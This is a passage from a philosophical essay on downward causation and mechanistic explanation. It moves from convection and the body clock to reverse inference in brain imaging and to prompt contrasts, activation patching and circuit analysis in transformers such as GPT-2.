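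Bechtel describes the molecules as constraining one another until a large-scale pattern forms, which then constrains each of them. A contributor to *Examples of downward causation?* cited Robert Bishop's work on convection and suggested that Craver and Bechtel's approach might not be able to handle the case, but wasn't sure.

Some of the constraint comes from the boundary. Moving the plates apart or turning up the heat changes the flow, but the plates and the heater are not parts of it. In McKenzie's example of a gas in an insulated cylinder, the piston also acts on the gas from outside. Pushing it in slowly raises the average energy of the molecules, because a molecule that hits a piston coming toward it at speed u bounces off faster by 2u.

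The surrounding fluid also constrains each part of a convection cell. A drop of dye in a rising current goes up and around because the fluid next to it pushes and drags it. That fluid is part of the convection cell but does not include the drop.

The whole cell, which includes the drop, doesn't seem to have any additional effect. The equations of fluid flow have terms for gravity, pressure and viscosity, but none for the cell. The boundary doesn't fully determine the flow, though, because small early disturbances can set the direction in which a cell turns, and the flow then keeps that direction. An earlier stage of the flow therefore affects what its parts do later, as Krickel's account allows.

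### The body clock

Many cells keep time with a chemical loop, which is Bechtel's main example. In mammals, a cell uses the genes *Per* and *Cry* to make the proteins PER and CRY. These pair up, enter the nucleus and block the proteins that switch the two genes on. Production falls until enough PER and CRY have broken down, and then it starts again. The cycle takes about a day. In a simplified form,

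dm/dt = s(R) − km

where m is the amount of *Per* RNA (the working copy of the gene), R is the amount of PER and CRY in the nucleus, s(R) is the rate at which the cell makes the RNA, and k is the rate at which the RNA breaks down. The rate s(R) falls as R rises. The delay matters: in fruit flies, the protein peaks several hours after the RNA.

Light resets the clock by increasing the production of *Per* RNA, but its effect depends on the time:

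| When the light comes | What is happening to *Per* | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Day | Production is already at its maximum | None |
| Early night | Production is falling, and light keeps it going longer | Delay |
| Late night | Production is rising again, and light speeds it up | Advance |

Bechtel takes this to show that the state of the whole clock constrains how its parts respond. But he also points out that the clock's phase, meaning where it is in its cycle, just is the concentrations of PER, CRY and related proteins. The phase therefore can't cause them. The proteins near the *Per* gene are what affect it. If a researcher could hold those proteins fixed while changing the rest of the clock, the gene should respond to light as before. The constraint on the gene then comes from other parts of the clock, not from the clock as a whole.

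The same is true one level up, among the neurons of the brain's master clock, which has about 10,000 on each side. When Welsh and colleagues separated such neurons in 1995, each kept its own rhythm, with widely varying periods. Connected neurons synchronize by sending one another chemical signals. Being in the network changes what a neuron does, but the change comes through the other neurons.

Bechtel has a better argument for treating the clock as a unit, which is that its core parts have many more connections with one another than with anything else. Zhang and colleagues found more than 300 other genes that affect the rhythm, but did not count them as core parts because they are much less interconnected. This gives researchers a reason to draw the clock's boundary around the core parts, but a group of parts can be a real unit without acting on its members.

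Whether constraining is causing depends on what does the constraining. Tilting a slope changes a marble's path, and raising PER levels changes what a gene does next. Both are causes on Woodward's account, and both are separate from what they affect. Bechtel says that a whole, by contrast, constrains its parts at a single moment. That can't be causation by the standards Bechtel shares with Craver, which require causes to be distinct from their effects. It is more like a restaurant bill, where the total and all the prices but one leave only one possible value for the last price without causing it.

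Bechtel also uses constraints to answer Kim. Physical laws alone don't determine how a marble will move, because its motion also depends on the slope, and Bechtel concludes that the physical world is not closed. But closure requires only that physical effects have physical causes, and a slope is as physical as a marble. Wilson makes the related point that a fair account of the atomic level has to include large and complicated arrangements of atoms, not just single atoms and pairs, because otherwise a reductionist would lose the argument by definition.

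### Measuring downward causation

Some researchers have tried to measure downward causation using information theory. In *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026) trace this work to a 2013 proposal by Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi to compare how strongly a system's present state determines its next one in detailed and coarser descriptions. Rosas and colleagues later defined downward causation without specifying which part it affects, while Yang and colleagues define it separately for each part.

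Their basic quantity is effective information, EI. To find it, set the source variables at random, with every combination equally likely, and measure how many bits of information they carry about the target at the next step. The downward causation on part j is

DCⱼ = EI(X → Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ EI(Xᵢ → Xⱼ′)

where X is the state of all the parts together, Xᵢ is the state of one part, and Xⱼ′ is the next state of part j. The measure takes the joint influence of all the parts and subtracts the influence of each one separately.

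In a system of two bits, the next state of the first bit could be the XOR of both, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| X₁ | X₂ | Next state of X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The two present bits together determine the next state, so their joint influence is 1 bit. Knowing only X₁ or only X₂ leaves 0 and 1 equally likely, so each separate influence is 0. The downward causation is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, the highest possible value for a single bit.

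Yet only two arrows in this system lead to the next state of X₁, one from each bit. Both bits are ordinary causes on Woodward's account. For example, with X₁ held at 0, changing X₂ always changes the result. Each bit's separate influence comes out as zero only because the calculation averages over the other bit, so two opposite effects cancel. Nothing besides X₁ and X₂ has to act on X₁. Their joint state is an arrangement of parts, which by Wilson's standard belongs to the same level as the parts.

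The measure therefore detects interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the value of another. Yang and colleagues divide it into interaction within the part's surroundings and what they call flexibility, the way a part's own state alters its response to its surroundings. In the two-bit system, flexibility accounts for the whole bit of downward causation. The body clock is similar, because the effect of light depends on how much PER is already present. When the score is high, an experimenter who changes one part at a time and averages the results could miss what controls the target.

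But the number doesn't depend on whether the target is a part of the system. If the two bits controlled a lamp in another room by the same rule, their joint influence minus their separate influences would still be 1 bit, and nobody would call that downward causation.

The score also depends on giving every combination equal weight. If X₂ is 1 only 10% of the time in normal use, X₁ alone carries about 0.53 bits about its own next state, and the same subtraction gives about 0.47 bits, even though the wiring hasn't changed. The standard score measures what the mechanism could do across all its possible states, which may be quite different from what it usually does.

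Finally, the result depends on how we divide up the system. Let S be 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. S and X₂ together describe the same states as X₁ and X₂, but S alone determines the next state of X₁, so the score falls from 1 bit to 0 when S and X₂ are the sources. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues grouped the six nodes of a network into three pairs, the joint effects disappeared from the causal graph, leaving only one-to-one influences between the pairs.

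## Inferring mental functions from brain activity during a task

Researchers who scan people's brains choose an instruction and a stimulus, and assume that these will make a person remember a list or understand a sentence. Nobody can set a mental process directly, the way a physiologist can set a membrane's voltage and watch the ion channels respond. The scanner measures changes in blood flow and oxygen, which lag a few seconds behind the activity of nearby neurons.

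The instruction and the stimulus correspond to the tap on the worm's head, and the person's answer corresponds to the worm's backward movement. When someone reads a sentence, the words on the screen cause activity in the temporal lobe. If that activity is part of understanding the sentence, the understanding doesn't cause the activity. Neuroscientists usually ask more practical questions, such as which regions a mental process engages and whether they can infer from activity in a region which process is under way.

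### Subtracting a control task

The whole brain is active all the time, so a scan during one task means little by itself. Researchers therefore also scan people during a control task and subtract that activity from the activity measured during the task of interest. The method goes back to the nineteenth-century physiologist F. C. Donders, who subtracted reaction times to estimate how long a mental step takes.

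Subtraction relies on pure insertion, the assumption that adding one mental step to a task leaves the other steps unchanged. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, explain how easily this assumption fails. Suppose that people only look at pictures in one condition, and press a button whenever a new picture appears in another. If pure insertion held, subtracting the first scan from the second would leave only the activity involved in planning and making the movement. But people who have to respond will probably watch the screen more closely, which also changes activity in their visual areas. Similarly, making a memory task harder can frustrate some participants, so the scan may pick up activity related to frustration as well as memory.

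*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) tested the assumption on people naming objects, which requires them to recognize an object and retrieve its name. These invented numbers for the activity of one region illustrate the pattern it found:

| | No object to recognize | Object to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| **No name to retrieve** | 0 | 4 |
| **Name to retrieve** | 0 | 7 |

Subtracting the region's response during object recognition from its response during object naming gives 7 − 4 = 3. This difference is an interaction, because retrieving the name changes how the region responds to the object but has no effect when no object is recognized. A researcher who made only this comparison might conclude that retrieving names activates the region on its own. The experiment found this kind of interaction in the inferotemporal cortex, which responds to objects.

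Detecting an interaction requires a factorial design, which varies both steps independently, filling in all four cells of the table. In *Modules and brain mapping*, Friston and Price recall that early brain mappers mistakenly attributed the extra activity to the added process. By 2011, every experiment their own unit had run for nearly a decade had used at least two factors. But a factorial design can reveal interactions only between the factors that experimenters chose to vary. In the comparison of sentences with nonsense, for example, sentences may also hold people's attention better.

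### From process to region and back

Researchers make a forward inference when they conclude that a task engages a brain region, for example that viewing pictures of fearful faces reliably activates the amygdala. A reverse inference goes from a region's activity to a mental process, as when someone infers from an active amygdala that a person is afraid. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* gives this example of reverse inference and notes that learning, surprise and attention also activate the amygdala.

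In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack (2006) complained of an "epidemic" of reverse inference. In one study, the striatum, a region often associated with reward, was more active in rats suckling their pups than in rats receiving cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

As a deduction, this commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent: if it has rained, the grass is wet, but wet grass doesn't prove that it has rained. It can still be evidence of rain, and Bayes' rule tells us how strong the evidence is. Let COG mean that a certain mental process is under way and ACT that a certain region is active. We can write the probability that both are true in two ways:

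P(ACT | COG) · P(COG) = P(COG | ACT) · P(ACT)

Dividing both sides by P(ACT) gives

P(COG | ACT) = P(ACT | COG) · P(COG) / P(ACT)

The region may be active with or without the process, so

P(ACT) = P(ACT | COG) · P(COG) + P(ACT | not COG) · P(not COG)

Forward inference supplies P(ACT | COG). Reverse inference also requires the prior, P(COG) (how likely the process was before anyone looked at the scan), and P(ACT | not COG) (how often the region is active when the process is absent).

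Poldrack draws this as a diagram with arrows from tasks to mental processes and from processes to brain activity. The formula requires only a correlation between process and activity, so it works equally well if the activity is part of the process, an effect of it, or an effect of something that usually accompanies it. The arrow from process to activity therefore need not represent interlevel causation.

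### Language and Broca's area

Poldrack tested the common inference that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means someone is using language. He counted how many of the 3,222 experimental comparisons then in the BrainMap database, drawn from 749 papers, reported activity inside a cube 20 millimeters wide in that area.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
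| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

If language is as likely as not beforehand, P(COG) = 0.5, and

P(COG | ACT) = (0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

This matches the figure Poldrack reports. The ratio of the two shares, 0.191/0.085, is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. It is about 2.3, so even odds become 2.3 to 1. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. Finding *no* activity in the cube would be even weaker evidence, since it would lower the probability of language only from 0.50 to 0.47.

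An even prior is just an illustration. About 27% of the comparisons in the database concerned language, and with that prior the posterior probability falls to 166/365, or 0.45. So a comparison picked at random from those that activated the cube would more likely than not be unrelated to language. The next table shows how the posterior depends on the prior and the Bayes factor.

| Prior | Bayes factor 2.3 | Bayes factor 4.5 | Bayes factor 10 |
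|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The Bayes factor measures how selective the region is, meaning how much more often it is active when the process occurs than when it doesn't. Smaller regions seem to be more selective. Poldrack got a Bayes factor of 4.5 with a cube 4 millimeters wide at the same place and only 1.7 with one 40 millimeters wide. The region people often call "Broca's area" is about 20,000 cubic millimeters, more than twice the volume of the 20-millimeter cube, so many everyday inferences from activity there are probably weaker than Poldrack's.

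A researcher can't make a region more selective but can often raise the prior by choosing a task likely to engage the process or by collecting other evidence. Greene and colleagues, for example, scanned people who were considering moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others. They inferred from the active regions that some dilemmas engaged emotion more than others. They also found that people who approved of such personal acts took longer to answer than people who disapproved, which they interpreted as a sign of emotional conflict. Poldrack thought this finding strengthened the inference. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique, still rejects the evidence from the scans because the regions take part in many other processes.

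The counts are also limited because BrainMap labels experiments by the broad topic they studied, such as "language" or "attention", which may not cover every mental process the participants used. For example, people may talk to themselves during a task that isn't labeled "language".

### Inference within a task

Hutzler (2014), in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, defends the method by restricting it to one task at a time. In the formula, every probability then becomes conditional on the task:

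P(COG | ACT, TASK) = P(ACT | COG, TASK) · P(COG | TASK) / P(ACT | TASK)

This can make a big difference. Suppose that a region is active 60% of the time when people sound out words in their heads. Across all tasks, it is also active 30% of the time when they don't, because music and arithmetic engage it too. The Bayes factor is then only 2. But nobody is doing arithmetic or listening to music during a reading task, and there the region might be active only 5% of the time when people aren't sounding out words. The Bayes factor rises to 12, and an even prior becomes 0.92 instead of 0.67. (These figures are invented.)

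In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) accepted this analysis but replied that researchers seldom use reverse inference this way. They usually turn to it when a region is unexpectedly active during an unfamiliar task, for which there are no earlier figures. Those figures are also hard to get, because researchers must already have another way to tell when readers are sounding out words. Hutzler's argument is therefore most useful where researchers already know a lot about the task.

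Some researchers rely on this kind of inference anyway. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* inferred from brain activity that physicists use processes such as inhibitory control when they consider naive ideas about science. It defended the inference partly on the basis of the task, but called the result a hypothesis that needs further testing.

### Large databases

Another approach is to estimate selectivity from far more experiments. In 2011, Yarkoni and colleagues introduced Neurosynth, a free database built by software that automatically extracts the coordinates of active locations and the frequently used words from published papers. For each location, it estimates the probability that a paper reporting activity there uses a term such as "pain".

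The anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, shows why reverse inference is useful. Nearly every kind of task activates it, including tasks involving pain, empathy and working memory, so forward inference reveals little about what it does. Using Neurosynth, Chang and colleagues found that activity there most strongly predicted task switching and holding back a response. They suggested that the region does something basic that most demanding tasks require.

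Neurosynth also led to a dispute, which Calzavarini and Cevolani describe in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, near the midline of the frontal lobes, is selective for pain. Yarkoni objected that they had compared z-scores, which reflect how certain an association is rather than how strong it is. A weak association can have a high z-score if enough studies report it.

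Yarkoni also warned that Neurosynth gives every term a prior of 0.5 by default, although only about 3.5% of the studies in its database involve pain, compared with 16% for memory. If activity raised the probability of pain from 0.5 to 0.8, the same evidence would raise it from 0.035 to only about 0.13. We also don't know whether pain is as rare in life as it is in published studies. Yarkoni said we can conclude "almost nothing" about pain in a particular study from activity in this region.

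Calzavarini and Cevolani find this too pessimistic. They point out that neuroscientists haven't agreed on how to measure the strength of a reverse inference. Some use the final probability and others use the Bayes factor, and the two measures can rank inferences differently. In the table above, a prior of 0.80 with a Bayes factor of 2.3 gives a final probability of 0.90, while a prior of 0.10 with a Bayes factor of 10 gives only 0.53, even though the second case has much stronger evidence.

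They also argue that researchers often use reverse inference just to find hypotheses worth testing, and that the inference can be much weaker for this purpose. For example, Pauli and colleagues used Neurosynth to study the striatum and found that activity in one part of it was associated with working memory and arithmetic, which most people had looked for in the cortex. The association gives researchers a reason to look in the striatum too, although it doesn't establish what the striatum does.

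### Decoding patterns

Averaging activity over a brain region loses information. According to *Whole-brain Transferable Representations from Large-Scale fMRI Data Improve Task-Evoked Brain Activity Decoding* (2025), Haxby and colleagues showed that the pattern of activity within the ventral temporal cortex can reveal whether someone is looking at a face or a house, even when the average activity is the same. Researchers now train software on many such patterns and test it on new ones, a method called decoding.

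Programs can identify what task a person is doing from brain scans far more accurately than by guessing. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe a program, trained only on other people's scans, that identified which of eight tasks a person was doing more than 80% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. Another program, choosing among 26 comparisons, was right more than half the time, compared with about 4% for guessing.

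But these programs choose from a short list, which makes the problem much easier for the same reason that restricting the task helps Hutzler. They also learn from labels that people supply. A program can learn to recognize scans labeled "working memory", but it can't check whether the tasks grouped under that label share a mental process.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

*Neurosynth Compose* (Kent, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to Neurosynth with a much larger database, which holds 37,648 studies and more than 1.3 million coordinates. Unlike the original, the successor lets researchers select the comparisons they want. The original often can't distinguish physical pain from the pain of social rejection, or an increase in activity from a decrease.

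Many researchers still use the older tool. *Individual differences in wellbeing are supported by separable sets* (2025) used a July 2018 version with 14,371 studies. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns* (2026) followed the now-standard procedure of correlating a new brain map with Neurosynth's map for each term and then ranking the terms. *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts* (2026) used this procedure, citing Poldrack's problem as the reason, and selected four relevant terms from the top 20 for each map.

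The procedure is less arbitrary than recalling studies that found activity in the same place, but it doesn't solve Poldrack's problem. A correlation between two maps measures how similar they are, not the probability that a process is under way, and it ignores the prior probability that the task engages that process. Researchers' expectations can also influence the inference again when they choose a few terms from a longer list.

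Reverse inference from one region during an unfamiliar task is therefore still weak, but it can be quite strong when researchers have a detailed pattern of activity and a short list of possibilities. Language model researchers face a similar problem when they use a model's active components to infer what it is doing.

### Activity without contribution

Even a perfect reverse inference would not show that a region helps to carry out the process. Weiskopf (2021), in *What Decoding Can't Do*, distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which treats activity as a reliable sign of a process, from functional reverse inference, which treats the activity as carrying out the process. Many decoding studies have evidence only for the predictive kind but draw functional conclusions. The rise in blood flow that scanners detect is also a reliable sign, but Craver does not count it as part of the mechanism.

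*Mental state decoders* similarly objects that decoding cannot separate neural mechanisms from their side effects. This seems right when scans are the only evidence, because the same stimulus could activate a region and produce the person's answer by separate routes, as with the tap and the worm's neuron.

Activity in the frontal lobes tends to be higher when people take longer to answer. Poldrack and Yarkoni point out that this activity could equally be a cause or a result of the delay. The scanner's signal adds up over time, so any region that works for longer will look more active, whatever the reason for the delay.

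To find out whether a region contributes, researchers have to see what happens when it is damaged or disrupted. If people with damage to a region can no longer read, but still see and speak normally, the region probably contributes to reading. If they read as well as before, the region may still contribute, because another may be able to take over. Biologists call it degeneracy when different structures can do the same job.

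Friston and Price give an example from three patients. One had damage to the left parietal cortex and to two neighboring structures deeper in the brain, the putamen and the insula, and had trouble reading. The other two each had damage to only one of these areas and could read. Friston and Price infer that the brain has two pathways, one through the parietal cortex and one through the putamen and insula, and that either is enough for reading.

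If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of damage to each pathway, and damage to one is independent of damage to the other, the probability of a reading problem is

- 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) if reading requires both pathways
- p₁ · p₂ if either pathway is enough

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.1, these are 0.19 and 0.01. In the second case, studying only patients with damage to a single area would make both pathways look irrelevant. Real injuries are less independent than this, since a single stroke often damages neighboring areas together, but researchers still need to compare different combinations of damage.

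Healthy people may also do the same task in different ways. *Multiple brain activation patterns underlying successful visual short-term memory* (2026) sorted participants into four groups with distinct patterns of brain activity and found no significant difference between them in age or in how well they remembered. Averaging across all participants could produce a pattern that few of them have.

Stimulation can test a region's role in a healthy brain and reveal what the region's activity depends on. In *Imaging neuroscience*, Friston imagines a visual area that responds more to words than to strings of made-up letters, which someone might therefore call a "word-form area". But the area might respond to any string of letters, and more strongly only when other areas retrieve the sound of a word. A researcher could use magnetic pulses to suppress those other areas and see whether the preference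 for words disappears. If it did, the visual area would not be recognizing words by itself, though it could still be a component of the mechanism for reading. As with the worm, the activity that the researcher suppresses or stimulates would have to match what normally occurs during the task, but a magnetic pulse affects many neurons at once.

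## What changes inside a transformer when the prompt changes

Researchers who study a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, have much better instruments than neuroscientists do. They can record every activation, rerun the model from the same starting point, and change one unit while leaving the rest alone. Unlike a human subject, the model stays the same between runs. In a prompt contrast, researchers run the model on two or more chosen prompts and compare its internal activity. Apart from tiny rounding errors, any difference in activity comes from the difference between the prompts.

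Researchers who change a transformer's prompt certainly change its input. It is less clear whether they also change its behavior, and through the behavior its parts. Craver and Bechtel raised this question with their example of Hal playing tennis.

### Prompt, components and output

A transformer computes its layers in a fixed order. In the notation of Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a forward pass is

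a⁽⁰⁾ = x

a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each layer l from 1 to L

y = a⁽ᴸ⁾

where x is the prompt, a⁽ˡ⁾ is the set of activations at layer l, f⁽ˡ⁾ is the calculation that the layer's weights determine, and y is the output. No earlier activation depends on y, so the output cannot change the components that produced it. (The software can add the output to the next input, but that starts another forward pass.) If a head is more active on one prompt than on another, and the model also gives a different answer, the prompt caused both differences.

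Researchers in the field describe their experiments in much the same way. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat the input as a cause, the output as its effect, and the components as possible mediators. This is close to causal betweenness, with the prompt in place of the tap on the worm's head. They measure how much a mediator matters by its indirect effect:

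IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output, z is the component, z₁ is its normal value on prompt x, and z₂ is a value the researcher substitutes. The prompt is the same in both terms. A prompt contrast changes x and lets z change along with everything else, so by itself it does not measure an indirect effect.

### Whether a prompt manipulates a behavior

Whether changing the prompt changes what the model is doing depends on what we mean by the model's behavior, though it is still natural to say that it does.

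| Meaning of "the behavior" | What a new prompt does to it | How it relates to the components' activity |
|---|---|---|
| The output, such as the word "Mary" | May change it | Comes after the activity |
| The general ability to complete such sentences | Leaves it unchanged | Depends on how the components would respond to many prompts |
| The whole process from prompt to output | Starts a different process | Consists largely of the activity |

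A general ability is a function from prompts to outputs. In ordinary use the weights don't change, so the function stays the same, and a new prompt only changes the point at which it is evaluated. Baumgartner and Casini made the same argument about tapping the worm.

The best argument that a prompt intervenes on a behavior depends on treating the behavior as the whole process. Completing a sentence takes many steps, and it seems arbitrary to call only the last one the behavior. On this view, a researcher who enters a prompt manipulates the model's behavior by starting it, just as a physiologist who asks Hal to play tennis starts the whole activity.

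This way of talking is acceptable, but it doesn't provide a cause that runs from the behavior to the components. The process consists of what the components do, so starting the process is the same event as starting the components' activity. The previous layer's activations and the weights determine the next layer's activations, and the equation for a layer has no extra term for the process as a whole. Woodward's looser definition would let the prompt count as an intervention on the process, but it has the same problem here as in the case of the worm and its neuron.

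Early stages of the process cause later ones, as Krickel's account allows. In a transformer, these stages are the activity of particular layers, so describing the layers instead leaves nothing out.

Describing a prompt change as a manipulation of the whole affects what researchers infer. Under Craver's original criterion, an important piece of the evidence that a part is a component was that it changed when the whole was manipulated. If any prompt counts as manipulating the whole, every unit that responds to the prompt meets that condition, including units that contribute nothing.

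### A network with three units

A toy network makes the problem concrete. It has two inputs, a and b, which can each be 0 or 1, and only a matters to the task. Its three units and its output are

h₁ = a,  h₂ = b,  h₃ = 1,  y = h₁ · h₃

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

h₂ is not connected to the output, and without h₃ the output would always be 0. A researcher who compares only the first and last rows, changing a and b together, would easily miss both facts. The output, h₁ and h₂ all rise from 0 to 1 while h₃ stays the same, so it looks as if h₁ and h₂ produce the output and h₃ plays no part.

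In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner offer a good analogy for units like h₂. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a sensitive instrument might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything. Similarly, inputs leave traces all over a network, but only some of them affect the output.

Varying a and b separately corrects the mistake about h₂. When b changes alone, h₂ changes but the output doesn't. The same method applies to real prompts if researchers can find prompts that differ in only one respect. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic: if every cheerful text in a collection is about holidays and every gloomy one is about taxes, researchers can't distinguish a response to cheerfulness from a response to holidays by analyzing that collection.

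*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how Chris Olah and colleagues studied neurons that seemed to detect curves in an image classifier, InceptionV1. To rule out that the neurons were detecting only a few particular curved objects, the researchers made artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves of any color, whether or not the shapes were filled in. They also traced the neurons' connections back through the earlier layers and set the weights of a similar network by hand, which then responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook conclude that understanding a network takes a coordinated series of experiments like these, as in biology, and that no single method is enough.

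Varying a and b separately doesn't correct the mistake about h₃, because h₃ is 1 in every row. Since a has no effect on h₃, a strict reading of causal betweenness would exclude h₃ from the mechanism. One could accept that and call h₃ a background condition, but deleting it would break the network.

Finding h₃ requires intervening on the unit itself, and the result depends on the kind of intervention. When a = b = 1, the output is normally 1. The next table shows the output for these inputs after a researcher changes one unit in one of three ways.

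| Intervention on the unit | Output after changing h₁ | Output after changing h₂ | Output after changing h₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Set it to its average over all four inputs | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Give it the value it has when a = b = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three interventions correctly show that h₂ doesn't matter, even though the last uses only the pair of inputs that misled the researcher before. But only setting the unit to 0 reveals that h₃ matters. Because h₃ is constant, replacing it with its average or its value on another input leaves it unchanged.

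Activation patching is a common method that copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Millière and Buckner explain it with the prompts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Germany is". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt, which it completes with "Paris", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Berlin" toward "Paris", the component carries information that affects the answer.

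This is strong evidence about components that treat France and Germany differently. Other components might register that the question is about a capital city. These do the same thing on both prompts, so patching them would have no effect. The researcher could find them by adding a prompt about the currency of France. But adding prompts will never reveal a unit that is constant across all prompts, like h₃. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Holding a magnet near the filings distinguishes them, though looking at or weighing them does not.

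### How GPT-2 picks a name

A sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, gets this right. They made prompts by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score, called a logit, was 3.56 higher on average, and that difference makes the right name about 35 times (e^3.56) as likely as the wrong one.

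Each prompt had a control version with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but the sentence no longer has one obvious ending. The original prompt was then run with one change: what one head sent directly to a later part of the model was replaced with what it had sent there on the control prompt. If this made the difference between the two names' scores much smaller, the connection mattered.

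Starting from the output and working backward, they arrived at this account:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Later heads pass this on and make the last group of heads take less information from "John".
3. The last group, the "name movers", take information mainly from "Mary" and raise the score of that name.

The full account includes 26 heads. To check what the name movers do in general, Wang and colleagues also calculated what each would output if it took information from a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

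The heads that detect the repetition might signal *which* name occurred twice or *where* it first appeared. These normally change together, as a and b do in the toy network, so one of their experiments varied them separately. When the researchers replaced these heads' activity with activity from sentences in which only the position signal was different, the score difference fell at least 88% as much as when they disrupted the heads in step 2 directly. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the score difference fell less than 8% as much, so these heads mostly signal position.

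The study was less able to find units like h₃. Wang and colleagues switched heads off by setting them to an average, because setting them to zero gave noisy results. They point out that an average preserves whatever is the same across the prompts. They averaged over the control prompts because every original prompt repeats a name, and an average over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated. But every prompt in both sets describes someone giving something to someone, so a head that responds only to this would have kept its normal value. They also left the model's blocks of neurons intact. When they removed all of these blocks after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task, so the 26 heads are at most part of the mechanism.

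Surprisingly, removing all three name movers reduced the score difference by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. The researchers called eight of these heads "backup name movers" and suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, had made the model robust to losing a few heads. An experimenter who ran only this test would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

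With the other heads set to their averages, the 26 heads reach 87% of the full model's score difference. This doesn't establish that the circuit is complete, because a much simpler set without the backups does about as well. Wang and colleagues therefore used a harder test. They removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were chosen randomly, but an automated search found some removals after which the two differed by as much as 3.09, close to the full model's original score difference of 3.56.

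Wang and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure. If the model's answer depends on which name occurs twice, a second mention of "Mary" should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another mention of "John" instead gave 0.4%, so the longer prompt did not cause the errors. They admit that someone could have found these prompts without knowing about the heads.

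This experiment also contrasts prompts, but it tests a prediction about behavior without looking inside the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that researchers neglect such evidence because they think of behavior as the opposite of mechanism. Different algorithms tend to fail on different inputs, so a model's pattern of errors can help show which one it uses. For example, a mechanism that compared the grammatical roles of the two names should not have been affected by Mary's good day.

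### What later work changed

The phrase "the circuit" now looks too definite, because a network may contain several circuits that explain the same behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when two inputs differ. They found many subnetworks that reproduced its output perfectly, and several incompatible accounts of what the units in a single subnetwork compute. A language model has far too many subnetworks to check this way, but there is little reason to expect a larger network to have fewer alternatives. Joshi and colleagues also cite evidence that circuits can be brittle on prompts unlike those used to find them.

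*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* accepts several accounts of one network, because there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts and different divisions suit different purposes. This is a good answer when two accounts address different questions, but it helps less here because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the question and the standards of evidence the same.

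*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and others wrong. It reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues found a much higher 99.3%, probably because they only required "Mary" to outscore "John" for a prompt to count as correct.

Researchers can make a model succeed only by changing its prompt or its components. When they compare successes with failures, they are still comparing two sets of prompts, sorted by outcome, and the sets may differ in other ways as well. If the model fails more often on rare names, for example, the comparison will pick out components that respond to rare names, whether or not they cause the failures.

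### Units that respond to sentences

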